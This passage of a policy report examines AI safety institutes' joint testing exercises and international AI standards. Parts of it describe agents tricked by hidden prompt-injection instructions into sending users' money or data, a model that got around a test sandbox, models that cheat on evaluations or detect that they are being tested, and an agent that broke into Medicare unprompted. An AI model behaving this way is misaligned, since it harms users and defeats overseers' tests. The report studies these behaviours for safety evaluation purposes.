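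Later cooperation looked more like parallel work for the same companies. In September 2025 OpenAI wrote that the American institute had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and that the company had fixed them within one business day. The British institute had been testing the safeguards against biological misuse in the same product and in GPT-5. This work was useful to OpenAI and its customers, but it produced no detailed joint report like those of 2024.

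That month the two governments also signed a wider technology memorandum, which included cooperation between the institutes. By December 2025, according to press reports, Washington had suspended the memorandum over trade disputes that had little to do with AI safety.

### Britain's other agreements

Britain has made similar agreements with several other countries, but they have produced fewer public results. The most visible result came from its partnership with Canada, announced in May 2024. In July 2025, the Canadian institute joined the Alignment Project, a British-led fund of initially £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under control. Hemmadi (2024), in *U.S., U.K. AI Safety Institutes to jointly develop tests*, reported that before Canada had an institute, a British minister said Britain would share information about tests and their results with Canada.

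The British institute formed a partnership with the French research centre Inria in February 2024 and made an agreement with Singapore that November. Neither has led to a comparable joint product. Their results have come mainly through the Network, where the same countries work in a larger group. More may have happened in private, since governments rarely publish confidential exchanges. A private warning about a dangerous model might be worth more than a published report, but other governments can't copy or check work they never see.

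### Who tests American models first?

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving the British institute access beforehand, although American bodies had received access. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of testing before a release. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had the model. He added that the institute had been able to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

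The wider policy became public later that month, in the week OpenAI and Anthropic launched more models. Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the US president, had asked both companies to wait for an American review before sharing new models with Britain. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard. It is less certain that the request explains what happened with Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* presents it as the cause, but Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports only that Anthropic appeared to have complied.

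A senior US official told Politico that prior review had been the policy for "every new frontier model". If so, Astra must have been reviewed before or during the British tests, and the policy still allowed foreign access to it. The Indian Express notes that British ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more generally.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed its request. The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* interpreted the change as a softer American stance on international safety work. The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He didn't name the others, which left open whether the institute had received Mythos 5.1. He credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers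 and technology executives together. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country dependent on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit.

The American government had a serious argument for going first. Officials wanted time to secure US systems before a new model reached foreign partners. A model that can find unknown flaws in common software is dangerous to anyone who hasn't repaired them, and each additional group of testers makes a leak more likely. Testing can also go wrong, as it did when the Chinese model Kimi K3 got around a sandbox at the British institute. Leaks are less of a concern if testers use the model on the developer's own servers, because they never receive its weights. The concern about unrepaired flaws remains even if the British testers do everything right.

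Britain can make much the same argument. It also has hospitals and government systems to protect, and Narayan said that two government pilots using frontier AI had found more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities. If Britain tests a model only after release, attackers get a head start over British defenders. The British institute also has several times the budget of its American counterpart. The results for o1 show that a second team can reach a different conclusion, and if only the American institute tested a model before release, nobody would notice such a disagreement until the model was in use.

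These aims conflict only if the American review has no time limit. Suppose a developer has a model ready for outside testing six weeks before release. The American institute could test it alone for two weeks, and the British institute could join for the remaining four. The US could keep the right to extend its review after a dangerous finding, provided it told Britain about the extension. The 2024 memorandum contains no such timetable, and the US office that made the 2026 request is not one of the two institutes the memorandum was meant to bring together.

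Two governments that trust each other can move quickly and share things they would never give a larger group. The American and British institutes tested an unreleased model about six months after their governments signed a memorandum, while the larger and more formal transatlantic council spent 16 months on definitions. But British testers need permission from the developer and, at least in practice, from the US government, and the memorandum guarantees neither. A binding agreement could oblige the US government not to interfere, though the developer could still refuse. Britain could pass a law making tests a condition of selling a model there. If the US government then forbade the tests, the company would have to break one country's rules or stay out of the British market, so the law would work well only alongside the binding agreement.

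## What have the AI safety institutes agreed on by testing together?

The safety institutes have agreed on a good deal about how to test a model, but on almost nothing about what to do after a bad result. Since November 2024, members of the Network have run three joint testing exercises, published eight principles for evaluations and written a guide for the people who run them. This work was needed because small differences in method turned out to change scores considerably. But the guide doesn't cover how to interpret results, and neither the guide nor the principles set a score at which a government should act.

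### Ten members and a narrower purpose

The Network held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, with the US institute as its first chair. At the meeting, the members issued a joint statement on assessing the risks of advanced AI. Risk assessment is broader than testing because it includes deciding how much a test result matters. By the time the members renamed the Network in December 2025, they had "re-focused" their work on the science behind evaluations, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They met that month in San Diego, alongside a large machine-learning conference. The United Kingdom took over as coordinator for 2026 and promised to turn the members' shared lessons into detailed guidance.

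The Network has the same ten members as in 2024, and China has never been one of them. The institutes have tested models in Mandarin without a Chinese institute taking part. Chinese testers can read the Network's published guidance, but they had no say in it, and their government has no particular reason to accept a score produced by the Network's methods.

### Three rounds of joint tests

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the pilot exercise, a test of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, in November 2024. It covered the model's academic knowledge, its abilities in several languages, and whether it invented facts when it should have relied on a text it was given. None of these is a dangerous ability; the institutes mainly wanted to learn how to test together. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the main lesson of the early exercises was that "small methodological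 changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes".

Two institutes might rent the same open-weight model from different companies, one of which stores the parameters less precisely to save memory. The institutes would then be testing models with the same name but different abilities, and might not notice the difference. *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns about this.

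Singapore led the next exercise, in February 2025, which tested whether safeguards work equally well in different languages. The institutes gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including English, French, Telugu and Kiswahili. The prompts covered five areas, including violent crime, privacy and jailbreaks. An AI model graded the answers, and people who knew the languages checked the grades. The strength of the safeguards varied by language and type of harm.

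The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents, which are models that plan a series of steps and use tools such as email or a web browser to carry them out. It was the largest exercise the Network had run up to then. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists participants from nine of the Network's ten members, all except the United States, where most frontier developers are based. The American institute still worked on the subject, and later wrote a paper with its British counterpart on how to analyse the records of such tests.

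Singapore led the part of the exercise on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The institutes gave each agent 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools to avoid real-world harm. Some tasks were plainly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless requests, but the agent would come across a file or website with a hidden instruction to send the user's money or private data to a stranger. In the leakage tests, the agent could also leak sensitive information just by carrying out some of the harmless requests. For example, one request was to post tweets from a file, and one of the tweets included a password.

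The two agents did badly. A large closed model passed 46% of the tasks on average, ranging from 33% to 57% depending on the language. A smaller open-weight model passed 23%, ranging from 14% to 35%. In the earlier language exercise, where models only had to answer in words, some pass rates reached about 99%. The comparison is rough because the two exercises used different models and tasks, but it suggests that a model that refuses to explain how to commit fraud may still help carry it out when acting as an agent.

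However, the agent with a 46% pass rate may have done nothing harmful in some of the tasks it failed. In the tasks with a trap, an agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or could not work the tools. An agent that sent nothing because it misused the email tool could get the same mark as one that sent a password to the wrong person. Such failures were common, at about 30% of the harmless tasks in English. To judge how dangerous the agent was, a government would need the two kinds of failure reported separately.

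### Why the scores differed

People could disagree about what counted as safe. Seah and colleagues ask, for example, whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Some annotators (the people who marked the agents' work) always chose pass or fail, while others more readily marked a difficult case as "not applicable". This difference alone could change an agent's score. Suppose an agent clearly passes 70 of the 156 tasks and ten more are borderline. An annotator who passes all ten would report a pass rate of 51%, while one who marks them "not applicable" would report 45%, because those tasks still count toward the total.

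Translation caused other differences. The institutes had to translate parts of the software tools as well as the tasks, and sometimes changed a name in one but not the other. If a Korean task gives a customer's name in Korean script but the simulated address book has it in English letters, the agent may fail to find the customer. The agent then gets a lower score in Korean for a reason unrelated to its safety.

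The institutes also tried using two AI models as judges, which would make testing much cheaper. One judge disagreed with the human annotators on pass or fail in about 23% of cases and the other in about 28%. In one task, the user asked an agent to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one, and the judges classified the request as harmless. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The judges were more lenient than people in most languages but stricter in Mandarin. Relying on them would therefore have made agents look safer in most languages than in Mandarin, even if the agents behaved the same way in all of them.

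The French and South Korean institutes deliberately varied the test. The original instructions had the AI judge identify the type of task, although the institutes already knew it. The French institute tried simpler instructions that left this step out and added a question about whether the tools had failed. The Korean institute varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with five runs at each step. It found no significant difference in how often the large closed model passed. Larger models generally passed more often than smaller ones, though one did worse on fraud than its smaller version. The cause was unclear, and the AI judge may have marked some failures wrongly.

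UK AISI led the part on hacking, in which testers from the United Kingdom, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open-weight models on two public sets of hacking challenges. They began with identical settings, including ten attempts at each challenge and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, then changed one setting at a time. One model became less accurate as the temperature rose, while the other hardly changed. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes, although UK AISI notes that more capable models might make better use of the extra tokens. The models ran into faults in the test computer on between 13% and 40% of the challenges they failed. The models could still have solved these challenges another way, but the scores probably understate their abilities.

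Chance also affected the results, because the tests on fraud and leaks used a single run for each model and language. For a score of 46% on 156 tasks, the 95% confidence interval is about 38% to 54%, and many of the gaps between languages are too small to mean much on their own. The institutes didn't claim otherwise, and said they were mainly interested in the method. The exercise is only weak evidence about which agents are safe, though it is good evidence that a test can easily mislead.

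### Eight principles and five open questions

In February 2026, the Network published the points on which its members agreed.

| Principle | What an evaluator should do |
|---|---|
| Clear objectives | Decide what the test is for before designing it, and state this in the report |
| Transparency and reproducibility | Explain methods and choices well enough for others to repeat the test |
| Suitable settings | Choose between measuring a model's best performance and its performance in ordinary use |
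| Quality assurance | Check for faults, for example by reading records of what the model did, even on a small budget |
| Separate reporting | Describe each test on its own |
| Readable findings | Write the main results so that policymakers can understand them |
| Validity | Give the uncertainty, and make the test resemble real use |
| Languages and cultures | Consider whether safeguards work differently elsewhere |

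Few experts would object to any of these principles, which limits how much the agreement proves. Some are still useful in practice, especially the one on reporting uncertainty. The American announcement described the agreement more narrowly than the British one. The title of NIST's announcement mentions only "Practices for Automated Evaluations", while the British title refers to AI evaluations in general.

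The members and the companies they met in San Diego left five questions open. They did not settle what evaluators should do first when money and time are short, what information they should share, or how to test a complete AI system, with its tools and safeguards, rather than the model inside it. By July, according to AISI, the French, Canadian and Singaporean institutes had each published a paper on one of these questions. Singapore advises building realistic test environments and combining fixed rules, AI judges and human reviewers. The participants also did not agree on how flexible a standard report template should be.

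The remaining question, whether evaluations should use a risk model, matters most for setting thresholds. A risk model describes how the ability under test could lead to harm. For a hacking test, it might describe who would attack a hospital, which steps of the attack they can't manage now, and which of those steps the AI model would make possible. Some participants pointed out that many tests, such as public tests of general ability, don't try to measure risk. But a government can't set a risk threshold on a test unless it has some idea of how the score relates to harm.

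### What the July 2026 guide asks evaluators to do

The Network completed its guide for the Seoul meeting in July 2026. The guide is for third-party evaluators, organisations that test other developers' models for governments and businesses. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) presented the guide to an Australian audience later that month.

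Much of the guide builds on an American document, NIST AI 800-2, which was still a public draft. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft contains voluntary practices for three stages of an evaluation: defining the objectives and selecting the tests, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The Network's guide has sections on the first two stages but none on the third. It refers readers to the American draft for further detail on almost every topic. The United States has therefore strongly influenced the Network's methods, even though it did not take part in the largest joint exercise.

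Suppose a ministry hires a company to find out how good a model is at discovering software flaws. Under the guide, the company first writes down the purpose of the work and exactly what it will measure. Finding a flaw and writing code to exploit it are different skills, so the company should measure them separately. It then looks through existing tests, because the guide doesn't cover how to build new ones. It should avoid tests on which all the leading models already score near the top, read some of the questions by hand, and consider the risk of contamination. Knowing how well human experts do also helps.

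Next, the company plans how to run the test. It must score every model's answers the same way, but it may word the instructions differently for different models. Instructions that suit one model can hide another's abilities, and the company might underestimate a dangerous model as a result. The Network calls the search for the right instructions and settings "capability elicitation".

If the company keeps adjusting its instructions during elicitation until the score on a particular set of questions goes up, the final score will overstate how well the model would do on new questions. The guide therefore recommends dividing the questions into three separate groups, with 2 to 5 questions for first experiments, 70–80% for adjustments and the remaining 20–30% for the result the company reports.

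This makes the score fairer but less precise. If the model gets 80% on the final 50 questions, the 95% confidence interval is about 67% to 89%. With all 200 questions, it would have been 74% to 85%. The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of questions matters more. An evaluator with thousands of questions could keep far more of them for the final score.

The company should start with small runs to catch mistakes. It should keep full records of the model's inputs and outputs, the model version, the provider and all the settings. If an AI model grades the answers, people need to check a representative sample of its grades. Someone should also read records of the model's work, because models sometimes cheat by looking up answers online or removing a check that their code fails. A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested.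 Evaluators should report any sign of this, but a model may detect a test without mentioning it.

The guide would have prevented several of the problems in the joint exercises. It doesn't make two scores comparable by itself, however, because evaluators still choose how many attempts a model gets. If a model has a 30% chance of solving each challenge on any one attempt, and the attempts are independent, its expected score with a single attempt is 30%. If one success in ten attempts is enough, the expected score is:

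1 − (1 − 0.3)^10 ≈ 0.97

Two institutes could both follow the guide and still publish scores of 30% and 97% for the same model. Each would have to state the choice it made, which would explain the difference to a careful reader but not to a minister who saw only the scores.

The guide also leaves out the kinds of test that the incidents of 2026 made most urgent. It covers automated tests of models and largely excludes agents, although the members' largest joint exercise, a year earlier, had tested them. It also excludes tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, rather than whether it can. The model that broke into Medicare was an agent, and people were alarmed that it did so without instructions. A high score on hacking questions would have shown that the model was able to break in, but not whether it would. AISI reports that further guidance will focus particularly on agents.

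### Agreement outside the institutes

Companies and universities run many of the tests that governments rely on, so an agreement among ten institutes covers only part of the field. A project called Evals-Consensus has tried to include more of the field. *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), a newsletter by evaluation researchers, reports that the project has published its first guidance after a public consultation and a Delphi study. In a Delphi study, experts answer questions separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own, usually over several rounds. The method is meant to stop a few confident or senior people from deciding the outcome.

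The project recommends shared practices for building, documenting, maintaining, using and reporting evaluations. This is broader than the Network's guide, which doesn't cover how to build a test. Individuals and organisations from several sectors signed a supporting statement. Such a consensus depends heavily on the list of practices that the experts receive at the start. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes a systematic review of evaluation practices that fed into a Delphi study on evaluation standards, probably this project. Two people checked each step of the review, but the reviewers admit that they relied on highly cited work and may have given too little room to newer or less popular views. Newer methods may matter most because the field changes within months.

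The guidance covers good testing practice, so it has the same limit as the Network's. A company can sign the statement, follow every recommendation, find that its model is dangerous and still release it.

### Does agreement on measurement have to come first?

States have good reason to agree on a testing method before they agree on a threshold. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, on the OECD's AI policy website, notes that the European Union, China and the United States govern AI differently, but that experts across jurisdictions increasingly agree that today's evaluations are inadequate. A good common test would be useful under all three systems. The European Commission could use a model's score to decide whether it poses a systemic risk, and an American agency could use the same score in a voluntary review.

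A threshold also means very little unless the testing method is specified. If two governments agreed to warn each other about any model that solves half of a set of hacking challenges, the model in the example above would fall below the threshold with one attempt per challenge but reach 51%, just above it, with two.

But governments can't leave the decision about consequences entirely until later. The Network's first principle is that evaluators should know what a test is for. The French paper goes further and recommends that they first establish which decision the work will inform and which results would change what happens next. Evaluators can follow that advice only if somebody in government has at least a rough idea of which result would be unacceptable.

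Better measurement won't remove the need for a political choice either. Suppose the agreed threshold is 50% and a model solves 23 of 50 challenges (46%). The 95% confidence interval runs from about 33% to 60%. One government might decide that the model has not reached the threshold, while another might require the developer to show that the model is safely below it. Even with 230 of 500 challenges solved, the interval would still include 50%. How much doubt to accept depends on how serious a mistake would be, and testers have no special authority to decide that.

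Waiting for better methods also has a drawback, because training runs keep growing in the meantime. The institutes took 20 months to get from their pilot exercise to a guide for the simplest kind of test. At the growth rate Heim and Koessler estimate, the largest training runs become about ten times larger in that time. The EU wrote its compute threshold into law before there was a settled way to count computation.

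The EU is also the member best placed to give the Network's methods some legal effect. As the Network notes in its guide, the EU's Code of Practice already requires model evaluations to be valid and reproducible. The AI Office can ask a company that signed the code to show that its evaluations meet this requirement. The *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* reports that the Commission has appointed the AI Act's scientific panel, whose experts can alert the AI Office to dangerous models. A method that institutes agreed on for scientific reasons could therefore affect how a regulator treats a company, even if the other nine members never adopt a threshold.

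The argument for measuring first is convincing for any single test, but not for the field as a whole, because there will always be newer models and unsolved problems of method. Governments could start with a test that their institutes already know how to run and treat an agreed score on it as a yellow line, which would commit them only to talk and to test again. The Network's guide describes preregistration as best practice, meaning that evaluators fix their plan and even draft the report of results before they begin testing the model. Governments could add to that plan the score at which they would contact each other. Since most of the institutes have no regulatory powers, a minister or a regulator would have to approve that score before the test began.

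## Can standards bodies write rules for frontier AI in time?

Standards bodies can agree on how a company should manage AI, but each of their main standards for this took more than two and a half years. None of these standards limits what a model may be able to do. Committees in Europe, the United States and China have tried faster methods, and some produced a text in about a year. Even with a faster procedure, members must still decide how much danger is acceptable, and so far they have been no more willing to do that than the safety institutes have.

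### One standard from proposal to publication

ISO and IEC write their AI standards in a joint committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), which first met in April 2018. Its members are national standards bodies with one vote each. Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, counted 39 participating members and 26 observers. By then, SC 42 had published 31 standards and was working on 35 more.

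The national bodies vote, and experts they nominate write the text in working groups. ISO expects these experts to act independently, not as national delegates. The table shows how the best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, moved through the procedure. Most of the rules come from ISO/IEC (2023) and the early dates from ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024).

| Stage | What happens | What it takes to move on | ISO/IEC 42001 |
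|---|---|---|---|
| Before the proposal | The committee studies whether the world needs the standard | For a management standard, a study that justifies it | Advisory group in October 2019; study in April 2020 |
| Proposal | Participating members vote, normally within 12 weeks | Two-thirds of those voting, and at least five members that name experts | SC 42 approves the project plan in October 2020 |
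| Preparation | A working group drafts the text | Consensus among the experts | From late 2020 |
| Committee | National members comment on each draft, normally for 8 weeks | Consensus, as the chair judges it | By 2022 |
| Enquiry | All ISO members may vote, over three months | Two-thirds of participating members in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | British comments close on 2 January 2023 |
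| Approval | A final yes-or-no vote, over two months | The same | Final draft on 22 September 2023 |
| Publication | ISO's secretariat issues the text | Nothing further | 18 December 2023 |

A committee can reach consensus without unanimity. Its leaders must try to resolve sustained opposition from an important interest, but they also judge whether such opposition exists and may proceed if they can't resolve it. Opponents can then appeal.

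A draft can meet the two-thirds rule in a formal vote and still fail, because no more than a quarter of the votes may be against it. If all 39 participating members voted and nobody else did, 26 votes in favour would satisfy the two-thirds rule, but the 13 against would be too many. The draft would need at least 30 votes in favour, so ten opponents could block it. European members might be able to do so by voting together, since 11 of the 22 participating members on an early list from ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 came from EU countries.

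The United States and China both take an active part in SC 42, making it one of the few places where their experts negotiate the wording of the same AI document. The American standards institute ANSI, a private organisation, runs the committee's secretariat, and ISO lists an American, Wael Diab, as chair until the end of 2027. In November 2024 a Chinese expert, Ning Sun, led one of the working groups. The European Commission can see the committee's documents but has no vote.

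Voting and comment periods add up to nearly ten months, even if one committee draft is enough. Drafting and answering comments take most of the remaining time. As many as 250 people attended SC 42's virtual meetings in 2022, according to ANSI's *Speaking the Same AI Language Starts with Standardization* (2022). An older ISO planner gave committees three years by default and two on an accelerated track. ISO/IEC 42001 took 38 months from when the project was approved and 50 from when the advisory group was created. ISO/IEC (2023) published it almost four months after the due date.

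SC 42 settled the technical content of its main AI standard just before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the product that made most governments take notice of AI. The AI Standards Hub, a British information service, gives a closing date for British comments on the standard about a month after that release. By the comment stage, a committee has already reached consensus on a standard's technical content.

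### What the standards require

ISO (2023) describes 42001 as a set of requirements for an "AI management system". A company that follows it writes an AI policy, assigns responsibility to named people, assesses the risks and effects of its systems, chooses controls, audits itself and corrects what goes wrong. Three related standards cover parts of this work in more detail.

| Standard | What it covers | Does it limit a dangerous capability? | Does it require a report on a training run? |
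|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | Managing AI throughout an organisation | No; the company sets its own criteria for risk | No; the company keeps records of data and computing resources for itself |
| ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) | Guidance on finding, judging and reducing AI risks | No | No |
| ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) | Guidance on assessing how a system affects people and society | No; the company sets its own thresholds for sensitive uses | No; the assessment can describe the model and its data |
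| ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) | Requirements for the firms that audit and certify companies under 42001 | No | No |

An annex to ISO/IEC 42001 suggests objectives and sources of risk for a company to consider. The contents list in Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2023) includes privacy, robustness and security among the objectives, and hardware problems and the level of automation among the sources of risk. It has no heading for biological weapons, cyberattacks by a model or loss of control. A developer can add these risks to its own assessment, but it decides how much of each risk to accept.

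One developer might add safeguards once its model solves 20% of a set of hacking tasks, while another might wait until its model solves 80%. Both could earn a certificate if they documented their reasoning and followed their own procedures. Anthropic obtained one in January 2025. The certificate is evidence that the company has a working management system, but not of what any particular model can do.

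Records kept under ISO/IEC 42001 could still help governments register training runs. A company that follows the standard should already have a description of the computers it uses and the origin of its data, so it could fill in a government form with little extra work. But the standard doesn't require the company to send those records to any authority. The certifying auditor may look at them, as an auditor in Illinois will from 2028, but has no duty to pass them on.

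### Cihon's case for international standards

The argument for using these bodies predates the current AI boom. In *Standards for AI Governance*, written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Cihon (2019) feared that countries would compete for AI companies by weakening their rules. He thought existing standards bodies could counter this because they already knew how to build agreement among experts and spread the results worldwide, which a new organisation would have to learn.

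He expected standards to bring three benefits. They could spread good practice, such as ways to make a system fail safely. They could build trust between rivals, because a laboratory that publicly commits to a standard discloses something, but not everything, about its methods. They could also reduce duplicated work. Modest agreements about definitions and measurement have sometimes led to binding ones. To protect the ozone layer, states first agreed on a framework convention and later on the Montreal Protocol, which restricts the chemicals that damage it.

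Cihon's argument depends on distinguishing standards that companies want to follow from standards that someone has to enforce. A phone maker gains from using the same network protocol as everyone else, so a common protocol needs little enforcement. A factory that reduces its pollution pays the full cost, while its neighbours get most of the benefit, so each factory is better off if only the others reduce theirs. A limit on dangerous AI capabilities resembles a pollution rule, because the developer loses sales or time while the limit mostly protects other people.

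A voluntary standard of the second kind therefore needs outside pressure, and the most direct source is a law. A legislature can require compliance or, as in the EU, give a standard legal weight by citing it. California's SB 53 takes a weaker approach by requiring large developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety frameworks. A new ISO standard on dangerous capabilities would therefore have some immediate effect in California, although a developer could explain that it had incorporated very little of the standard.

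Governments also put standards into contracts. The US Department of Defense cites them in requests for proposals and later checks whether the supplier complied, but its project managers may drop requirements that don't suit the project. Large companies make similar demands of their suppliers, and certificates can lower insurance premiums. Cihon's best example is ISO 14001, an environmental management standard. By 2017 companies in 171 countries held more than 360,000 certificates, although certification could cost over $100,000 for a single facility. He admits that the standard has not solved the larger environmental problems.

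### What the WTO rule adds

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules can push countries to adopt the same standard. Under the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, members must base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. Suppose ISO had a standard test for whether medical AI fails safely, and India imposed a completely different test on imported products. An exporting country could ask India to justify the difference and, if necessary, bring a dispute.

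However, the agreement doesn't oblige a country to regulate AI, and a country may depart from an international standard when urgent problems of safety or national security arise. Legal scholars disagree about whether it covers purely digital products. Cihon cites a 2015 WTO publication that counted about 25,000 notices of national measures but only six disputes. Enforcement has weakened since he wrote, because the WTO's appeals body has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019.

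The agreement also covers only products and related processes, which Cihon thought would exclude standards for basic AI research. It probably would not cover a duty to report a training run either, since the run takes place before there is a product to trade. WTO rules would then not help spread a register to other countries, but a country that introduced one would face little risk from a trade complaint.

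### Europe's late standards and the code that fills the gap

The EU gives standards more legal weight than any other large jurisdiction does, so their delay has hurt it most. In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the AI Act by the end of April 2025, covering ten topics that included risk management, data quality and human oversight. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, missed the deadline. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC agreed to let small groups finish the most delayed drafts and to skip the final vote on any draft that did well at the enquiry stage. They hoped to have the standards ready in the last quarter of 2026.

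In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, partly because companies did not yet have standards to follow. The EU has since moved those duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

JTC 21 can move quickly when it adopts a finished text. Its enquiry on ISO/IEC 42001 began on 20 November 2025, according to CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 42001*, and less than six months later, on 7 May 2026, Slovenia's standards institute published its edition of the resulting European standard (SIST, 2026). But a company that follows an adopted standard gets the presumption of compliance only if the standard is also cited in the Official Journal. The text is also a poor fit for the Act, because a company can build its management system around its own objectives, while the Act protects health, safety and people's rights. JTC 21 has therefore been writing a separate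 standard on quality management, which went out for public comment in October 2025.

None of the ten topics directly concerns frontier models. The Commission's request covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. For general-purpose models, the Act lets developers rely on the Code of Practice until a harmonised standard exists. Independent experts began drafting the code in September 2024, took comments from nearly 1,000 participants and finished in July 2025, about ten weeks late. Ten months is still very fast compared with the usual pace of standards committees.

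Leaving out the national votes saved time but gave the code less authority. A developer that follows it doesn't get the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard. Companies can also refuse to sign, as Meta did. A later standard could give the parts of the code that work more legal force, and JTC 21 would at least start from a text that several developers had already tried to apply.

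### Three faster routes

NIST tries to save time at the start of the process. In a pilot that started in 2025, it collects comments from companies, researchers and others and uses them to write a "zero draft", a nearly complete proposal. It then gives the draft to a standards body led by the private sector. In May 2026 NIST announced a task group for a zero draft on testing and evaluating AI, and restarted a separate group on chemical and biological security.

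A zero draft could shorten the preparatory stage, but ISO's proposal, comment and voting periods would remain. The groups' progress is also hard for outsiders to check. The groups belong to a consortium that NIST founded in 2024, and FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* found that NIST had published no record of the consortium's earlier meetings or results.

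ETSI, a European standards organisation for telecommunications and digital technology, based its AI cybersecurity standard on a British government code. The government consulted on the code in May 2024 and published it in January 2025. ETSI turned it into a technical specification that April. National standards bodies then approved a revised version as a full European standard, EN 304 223, which ETSI announced in January 2026. The standard's 13 principles cover a system's whole life, from design to disposal. For example, developers must keep track of their models and data and protect them from tampering.

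This is useful for frontier AI, since a thief who steals a model can remove its safeguards. However, the standard covers attacks on AI systems, not attacks by them. A developer could protect its model well and still run it without adequate limits on what it does to other people's computers, as happened in the Medicare case.

China's TC260 issued its generative AI security document in February 2024. It became a national standard, GB/T 45654, in April 2025 and took effect that November. The T in its number means the standard is recommended, but companies have strong reasons to follow it because the regulator decides whether they may offer their services to the public.

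Unlike the ISO standards, the 2024 version sets pass marks. A model should refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a set that it ought to answer. So a standards committee can set numerical targets for a model's behaviour when a government wants them. But these targets, like xAI's threshold for biology and chemistry, are based on refusals rather than dangerous skills.

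### Fort's plan for the safety institutes

Kristina Fort's 2024 paper proposes a larger role for the safety institutes, which represent governments and have the technical knowledge that many standards bodies lack. She rates three groups of countries on how quickly they could respond, how widely others would accept their work, and how much they know.

In Fort's first model, the institutes of ten allied countries and the EU, which had signed a declaration at the Seoul summit, would write standards for themselves. She rates this group high on speed and expertise but low on legitimacy, and thinks it could agree on safety thresholds. Other countries might adopt the standards voluntarily, and the group could later submit them to ISO and IEC. In her second model, the United States and China, with or without the allies, would agree on matters that build trust, such as plans for responding to incidents.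 The third model would leave the work in SC 42 and have the institutes advise their national standards bodies. She rates it high on legitimacy but low on speed and AI expertise, and considers it suitable for shared terms and technical compatibility.

Fort regards these plans as compatible. Different groups could write different standards, and the institutes would keep them consistent. The ratings are her own judgments, and events since 2024 have supported only some of them. The Network is close to her first model and has produced a common guide to testing, but its members have not agreed on any threshold. She also hoped that preparations for the French summit of February 2025 might produce an agreement with China, but nothing of the kind followed until the two governments began developing their alert channel in 2026.

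Governments may also bring their rivalry into standards bodies. Brookings (2024), a Washington research institute, warned that government involvement can damage the research-driven, bottom-up character that makes the standards system useful. NIST's renamed consortium aims, among other things, to promote American AI technology, and the US institute has instructions to help ensure American dominance of international standards. Fort notes American suspicion that China manipulates international bodies in its own favour. If both governments send officials to win, a committee that now argues mainly about technical points may find it harder to agree.

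### Is the process too slow?

The last column shows how much the largest training runs would grow in the time each standard took, using Heim and Koessler's estimate of about fourfold growth a year. The starting points aren't identical, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Document | Counted from | Finished | Months | Growth of the largest runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Approval of the project, October 2020 | December 2023 | 38 | About 80-fold |
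| ISO/IEC 42005 | Decision to hold the proposal vote, April 2022 | May 2025 | 37 | About 70-fold |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Decision to hold the proposal vote, November 2022 | July 2025 | 32 | About 40-fold |
| TC260's generative AI standard | First version, February 2024 | April 2025 | 14 | About fivefold |
| ETSI's security specification | British draft, May 2024 | April 2025 | 11 | Between three- and fourfold |
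| EU Code of Practice | Start of drafting, September 2024 | July 2025 | 10 | About threefold |

A compute threshold written in October 2020 would have been badly out of date by the time ISO/IEC 42001 appeared. ISO committees usually review a standard only every five years, although they may start a revision sooner. These delays matter less for rules about management, since a company needs someone in charge of risk whether its model has a billion parameters or a trillion. A committee could put numbers and tests, which go out of date much faster, in a separate document.

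*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), which Fort co-wrote, argues that the institutes' expertise and funding make standard-setting better and faster. Little evidence supports this so far. The Network took 20 months to get from its pilot exercise to a testing guide, which was faster than SC 42's usual pace but slower than the three fastest documents in the table.

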